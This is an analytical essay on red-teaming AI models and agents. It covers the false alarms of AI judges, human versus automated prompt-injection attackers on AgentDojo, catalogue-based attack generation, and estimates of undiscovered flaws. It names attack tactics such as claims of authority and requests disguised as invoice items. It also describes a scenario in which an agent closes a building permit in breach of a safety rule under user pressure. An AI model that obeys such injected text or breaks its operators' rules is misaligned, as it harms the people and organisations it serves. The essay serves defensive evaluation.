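| Real successes in 10,000 attempts | Reported successes | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% |
| 50 | about 247 | 19% |
| 500 | 665 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 4,850 | 98% |

Most of the successes that a judge reports on a resistant model can thus be false, even if the judge is as accurate as it was on the easily broken model researchers used to validate it. This matters more as models improve. When OpenAI replayed old human attacks against GPT-5.6, the only apparent success was a grading error.

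*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to look for harm caused by memory in agents that remember earlier work. In 855 comparisons, the judge flagged 161 cases, of which a human annotator confirmed 81. It missed none of the annotator's cases and agreed with the annotator about 91% of the time, even though about half of its alarms were false.

Agreement is therefore a poor summary when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the second dataset that Mu used, 73 of 330 outputs were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another test collection, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the outputs it flagged as successful jailbreaks were. *AdversaBench* (2026) describes the same problem with agreement between AI judges. Two judges that each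 randomly marked 95% of outputs as failures would agree on about 90% of them.

The more times a test tries a request, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. Many studies count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the replies to a request. With a 2% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 50 harmless replies have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false alarms inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged outputs that people had confirmed. The paper suggests collecting several flagged outputs for each request before trusting the result.

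An attacker that learns from the judge could distort the results even more, because it searches for outputs that the judge gets wrong. The false-alarm rate would no longer stay at 2%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as several attacks went through more rounds of refinement, so the extra rounds did not reliably produce more harmful replies.

A second judge would solve most of this if its errors were independent. In the 10,000-attempt example, requiring two such judges to agree would leave about 45 real successes and four false ones. But judges often fail on the same cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked at outputs that every other judge had misjudged and found that the remaining judge was right as little as 17% of the time. It concludes that combining judges is not enough.

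The three-model vote in *INFUSE* suggests the opposite. I suspect the results differ because an agent's record contains actions that a judge can check, while the text of a jailbreak reply may be ambiguous. Pairing a language model with a programmed check seems more promising than pairing it with another language model, because the model and the check use different evidence.

### Human reviewers

Researchers measure AI judges against people, but people also disagree with one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that its researchers reviewed 90 assignments by outside labellers and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful. The labellers of the 219 *INFUSE* runs also agreed strongly, but their votes were tied on three runs.

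Reviewers also need a definition of a successful attack. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they labelled a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would never have worked. JailMeter, one of the judges in Mu's comparison, requires a sufficiently complete answer. The same useless instructions could therefore count as a success under the first definition but not the second, even if both were applied correctly.

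Chouldechova and colleagues treat any judge as a stand-in for success criteria that someone has to define first. They add that a precise definition can still be silly. A tester could define every reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe and count such replies perfectly, but the count would not measure safety.

If a reviewer needs two minutes per attempt, checking all 10,000 attempts in the example takes 333 hours, while checking only the 247 flagged ones takes about eight. Reviewing only the flagged attempts removes the false alarms but cannot recover the successes that the judge missed. The judge in the example misses two or three of the 50 successes, and one that misses 40%, like the single judge in *INFUSE*, would miss 20.

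### Who decides what to look for

Somebody has to decide what counts as harm before any check can run. For AnonVul, researchers specified the forbidden result of every flaw. Nguyen and colleagues wrote all the attacks in their 56 scenarios by hand and gave each scenario conditions that a program could verify. In the research that Kim and colleagues reviewed, people also did much of the work, including choosing where to plant the malicious text. The text mostly followed known patterns, such as role-play, though researchers had begun to train small models to write it.

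Even when a program writes every attack, a person's instructions influence what it finds. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested this by changing the attacking model's instructions while keeping the model and its method fixed. They took five sets of instructions from real red-teaming exercises, adapted each to physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy, and wrote three versions of each adaptation: broad, narrower and very specific. They used the resulting 45 sets of instructions for 22,500 attacks on five models.

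More specific instructions did not reliably raise the success rate. For physical harm, it fell from 14.6% of attempts with the broadest instructions to 12.5% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it was 20.7% with the broadest instructions, 16.0% with the intermediate ones and 22.7% with the most specific. Changing the area of harm typically altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which typically altered them by 1.31. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of harms a test covers is largely "a design decision, not a discovery".

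The differences are modest, and some could reflect errors by the single AI judge that graded all the replies. The researchers got similar patterns with a stronger attacking model. The conclusion about coverage depends little on the exact percentages, because an attacker instructed to seek physical harm will produce little evidence about an airline's refund rules.

### Scenarios written by models

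Models can now write scenarios as well as attacks, which might remove the need for people to think of each harm. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as fully automated, and the system generated most of its 1,072 agent scenarios, but it still relied on people. The researchers defined 16 types of risk, and human experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each, which GPT-5.4 used as examples to generate 100 more per type. A scoring process removed the seriously flawed ones and kept a varied set of 60 per type to meet a quota, and experts spot-checked the results. Because of the quota, the 60% kept is not a measure of how many generated scenarios were valid.

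One scenario from the system is set in a building-permit office. The agent must not close a permit while a fire-safety inspection is outstanding and a supervisor has yet to confirm, but it does so when a simulated user presses it to hurry. The rule is specific to one workplace, much like the coupon limit, and the scenario includes a way to detect the violation. So models can evidently help write tests of this kind.

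But the workplace was fictional, so the rule could hardly be wrong. In a real permit office, someone would have to confirm that the rule exists and that the model had not left out a more important one. GPT-5.4 wrote the scenarios, acted as the attacker and was the main judge. If it omitted a type of harm from the scenarios, it might well miss the same harm when grading them. Jia and colleagues checked its verdicts with three other models and with people, but those checks don't show what the scenarios left out.

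A more direct test would give a model the documentation of a real product, ask it to list what the product must never do, and compare the list with failures that people found independently. AnonVul comes fairly close to this for ordinary software, because the agents had to work out each rule themselves. They usually missed the flaw.

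## How should testing be divided between people and machines, and how can one estimate what both missed?

Whether a company should pay for both experts and an automated attacker, rather than just one, depends on how much their findings overlap, which few studies have measured. A test published in September 2026 comes closest to measuring this, because seven experts and two automated attackers worked on the same scenarios.

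### Seven experts and two programs

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that turns any text an agent fetches into an image of that text. Models can read such images but are much less likely to follow instructions in them. To test the defence, the researchers hired seven experienced red-teamers for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. The red-teamers attacked four models in AgentDojo's banking scenarios. After each attempt, they could see the agent's reply and the tools it had used, and revise the attack.

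The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 (13%) worked against at least one model, with or without the defence. Their work cost about $139 an hour, or $52 for each attack that worked. The hourly cost was more than twice that of the better version of ARTEMIS, although ARTEMIS did a different job.

One of the automated attackers learned to write short endings for a fixed attack text. The other was a language model that wrote whole attacks, received the target's response and tried again. Zhang and colleagues then replayed every attack found by any of the three methods against every model. They counted a scenario as broken if any attack worked.

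| Model | Experts, no defence | Experts and programs, no defence | Experts, with defence | Experts and programs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The paper warns against comparing these columns directly because the experts attempted 42 scenarios and the pooled results cover 45. But the pooled percentages for these four models fit only a total of 42. For example, 83.3% is 35 out of 42, and no whole number out of 45 gives that percentage. If 42 is right, the experts broke 20 scenarios on the undefended GPT-5.4 mini and the programs added 15 more. Even if the total was 45, the three extra scenarios could explain only a small part of the difference.

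The programs added nothing on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but the researchers only replayed attacks that the programs had developed against other, mostly weaker models. Such attacks often fail on stronger models, so the result doesn't show what the programs would have found by attacking these two directly.

The paper also doesn't report how many of these banking scenarios the two programs broke between them without the experts' attacks, so it shows what the programs added to the experts' work but not the reverse. It does describe one successful human idea, making the attacker's request look like a routine part of an invoice. This worked on all four models in one scenario. On Claude Opus 4.7 it also worked in three others, while more elaborate attacks that claimed special authority often failed.

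### Searching for different attacks

An automated attacker that is rewarded for each success tends to repeat what worked before. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) describes an attacker designed to find many different ways of breaking a target. The attacker works from a catalogue of prompt injections sorted by how the text gets a model to obey. The catalogue has six classes, such as social engineering and obfuscation, which divide into 34 techniques and 132 narrower variants.

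For each scenario, AutoPI first tries an existing attack, called a seed. If that fails, a language model writes one attack for each of the 132 variants. The same model then diagnoses each failed attack and revises it up to three times. AutoPI stops at the first success or after 529 attempts. Its two metrics are the share of scenarios broken and the number of techniques that worked at least once.

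They compared AutoPI with other recent attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target model. Each attacker had about the same computing budget, including any training, for the success rates below. For some attackers, the technique counts come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the catalogue | 42.9% | 31 |
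| AutoPI, only reworking the seed | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |

Climbing the Hill, which learned to attack through reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI did with the catalogue. But more than 99% of its successful attacks involved a claim of authority. Training a model only on those attacks might leave it exposed to other kinds. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which adding attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

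Low variety in attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. In another cited result, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently did not explore it enough.

AutoPI has an advantage on the technique count because it writes its attacks from the same catalogue that the researchers use to score them. The researchers labelled every attack from its text, regardless of the attacker's intent. When they compared 98 successes from each, AutoPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than in the table. By a measure that did not use the catalogue, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied on scenarios that the seed could not break, but PIMiner's were at least as varied over all scenarios.

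The results on a stronger model are too close to rank the attackers. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each and the seed alone broke 4.

AutoPI varies the way an attack persuades the model, but the benchmark still supplies the harmful goal and the place where the text goes.

### Giving a program a human's attack

One way to combine human and automated testing is to have a person find an attack and a program produce variations on it. The seed attack that comes with AgentDojo was written for its scenarios and succeeded in 10.4% of them on Qwen3.6-35B. When AutoPI used its 529 attempts to rework that seed, it succeeded in 67.0%, compared with 42.9% when it worked through the catalogue. But 99% of the successful variations kept at least one of the seed's techniques, so the program mostly extended the original idea.

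The method needs a good seed. The same text broke none of the 41 scenarios in the public release of Gray Swan's contest. Reworking it broke 12 of them, while working through the catalogue broke 14.

OpenAI has similarly used human findings to build repeatable tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how outside testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its protections, including ways to get sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. OpenAI gave the testers' prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more like them. A GPT-4-based classifier then checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote each harmful request.

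Human testers can also identify a rule that nobody had thought to test. Red-teamers testing GPT-4o's voice feature noticed that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. The imitation was unintended, so a list of attackers' goals might well have omitted it. Once OpenAI knew of the problem, it could build an automated test to detect when the voice differs from the approved one.

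### What the companies say people are for

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for bringing in outside experts. The experts discover new kinds of risk, look for ways around existing protections, contribute specialist knowledge of fields such as medicine or regional politics, and provide an assessment independent of the company. A program could do much of the searching for ways around protections, but it would be less able to provide an independent assessment if the company being assessed had built it.

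OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes automated attackers as good at producing many attacks but poor at varying their tactics. They tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work. Two years later, *Climbing the Hill* still found repetition, although the repeated strategy worked very well. OpenAI also described using a language model to suggest harmful goals, so even in 2024 people were not choosing goals entirely on their own. However, the examples it gave, such as advice on stealing a car, were harms that almost any developer would think of.

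Microsoft's red team drew similar lessons from testing more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) concludes that automation helps to cover more of the possible risks but that people are crucial. Microsoft says human judgement is needed to decide which risks matter most and to design attacks on whole systems. SecurityWeek's *AI Won't Take This Job* reports that the company's researchers also stress cultural awareness and emotional intelligence, which they believe machines can't replicate.

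These accounts draw on long experience, but they are not controlled comparisons and they predate GPT-Red. Other evidence best supports the claim about whole systems, since people made most of the published discoveries that involved combining components. The claim about emotional intelligence is harder to assess without a test in which people and current models look for the same emotional harms.

### People and programs get different instructions

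Some of the apparent difference between human and automated testers may come from their instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 red-teaming exercises with people and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people more often concerned a particular field, such as healthcare, and usually included rules about what not to do. Instructions for AI attackers tended to ask for harmful behaviour in general and often stated that no legal or ethical limits applied.

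Human and automated testing were also organised differently. People often moved between attacking a model and judging its replies, while an AI attacker usually had one role and received a score after each attempt. Exercises with people lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Automated methods more often had a query limit, such as 20 for one well-known method.

If doctors look for medical errors while a program looks for "harmful content", the doctors will probably find more medical errors, but the program might have found some of them if it had been given the doctors' instructions. A fair comparison would give both the same description of the product and the same list of concerns.

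The wording of instructions can matter even when the attacker stays the same. In the simulated attacks that Feffer and colleagues ran, 21.7% succeeded when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The instructions came from only five original texts, so other differences between those texts may explain these gaps. All the attackers were AI models, so the results may not apply to people.

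### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When two testers examine the same system separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist:

total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) / flaws both found

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here, A's findings serve as a sample of all the flaws, so if B found half of them, B probably found about half of all the flaws, and the total is about twice B's count. If A found 20 flaws and B found 30, including 10 of A's, the estimate is 60. Together they found 40, so about 20 remain undiscovered.

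On WackoPicko, the scanners found 8 flaws and the students found 15, including all 8 that the scanners found. The formula gives 8 × 15 / 8 = 15, but the site had 16 flaws. Neither group found the forceful browsing flaw. Because the students found everything the scanners did, the estimate equals the students' own count and includes no flaws that both groups missed.

An error of one flaw in 16 is small, but the error can be much larger. The formula assumes that A's success in finding a flaw makes B no more or less likely to find it. In practice some flaws are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Suppose a system has 50 easy flaws, each of which either tester has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, for which the chance is 20%:

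| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Tester A finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Tester B finds | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Both find | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The testers have found 66 flaws between them, so they would conclude that about eight remain, when the real number is 34. Their findings overlap heavily because both mostly find the easy flaws, but the formula treats a large overlap as evidence that they have found most of the flaws. If neither tester could find any of the hard flaws, the estimate would leave them out entirely.

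Human and automated attackers of AI systems probably share many blind spots. Language models learned from text that includes people's published attacks, and people read those attacks too. In a contest, both are also given the same goals and success check. An estimate of what both missed, based on how much their findings overlap, is therefore best treated as a minimum.

The opposite error, an estimate that is too high, occurs when testers specialise. On OpenMRS, exploratory testing found 185 flaws and static analysis found 823, but static analysis shared at most one flaw with any other technique. If it shared one with exploratory testing, the formula gives an absurd total of 152,255 flaws, because the two techniques mostly detect different things. The formula is more useful when applied to one type of failure at a time, with two testers who could both plausibly find it.

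For a language model, testers first need something they can count, such as the breakable scenarios on a fixed list. AutoPI's results are a rare case where the true total is known. Against Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded with 31 techniques and its three rivals together succeeded with 28, and 25 techniques worked for both. The formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35, and the catalogue contains 34, all of which worked for at least one attacker. The estimate is very good, but it doesn't cover techniques that nobody has catalogued.

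The formula can't be applied to the banking scenarios that Zhang and colleagues used, because they did not publish the overlap. On the undefended GPT-5.4 mini, the experts broke 20 scenarios and the programs broke 15 others. If the programs had broken 30 in all, the overlap would be 15 and the estimate 40. If they had broken 20, the overlap would be 5 and the estimate 80, although only 42 scenarios existed. Researchers who compare people with programs could allow such estimates by reporting how many flaws each side found and how many both found.

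The experts and the program also have to work separately at first. If the program starts from the experts' attacks, it will tend to break the same scenarios, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of what both missed too low. A company that also wants to seed the program with human attacks can do so after recording each side's separate results.

### Dividing the work

The best division depends on whether someone has already named the harm, and whether a program can recognise it.

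| Type of failure | Who should do most of the attacking | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A known harm with a visible result, such as private data reaching an outside address | Automated attackers using varied techniques | People to check a sample of the verdicts |
| A known failure that may return after an update | Automated attackers, starting from old attacks | New variations, since a model may resist only the old wording |
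| A breach of one product's own rules | Automated attackers, once they have the rules | People who know the business to write the rules and look for missing ones |
| A harmful reply reached through a long conversation, or an attack hidden in an image | Both, since GPT-Red is reportedly weaker at these | Separate records of what each side finds |
| A harm that arises from an unexpected combination of components | People with access to the whole product and few restrictions on what to try | A program to vary and repeat what they find |
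| Harm without an attacker | Neither, since ordinary use can cause it | Programs to search records of use, and people to decide what counts as harm |

There is a good case for automating most of this testing. AutoPI made about 305,000 attempts on AgentDojo in 96 hours of processor time, while the seven experts submitted fewer than 3,000 attacks in 144 hours. A developer that updates its model every few weeks can hardly pay for a new human campaign each time, but it can rerun a program. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that red-teaming can harm testers psychologically, because they have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. With automation, someone still has to review the worst results, but far fewer people have to produce them.

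More attempts do not add to the list of harms being tested for, though, and the agents tested on AnonVul usually failed to work out missing rules for themselves. People's time is therefore most useful before the attacks, to decide what counts as a failure, and afterwards, to check the verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues expect the checking to require more expertise as models improve, since fewer people will know enough to judge, for example, whether an answer in biology is dangerous.

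For example, an airline's refunds staff might spend a few days listing what its AI customer-service agent must never do, and an automated attacker could test every item before each release. A few outside experts could examine the whole system once or twice a year without seeing the automated attacker's results. If they repeatedly find no new ways to leak passengers' data but keep finding refund rules that nobody wrote down, the airline should shift their hours from leaks to refunds. It should still have someone new look for leaks occasionally, because the experts and the automated attacker may be missing the same ones.
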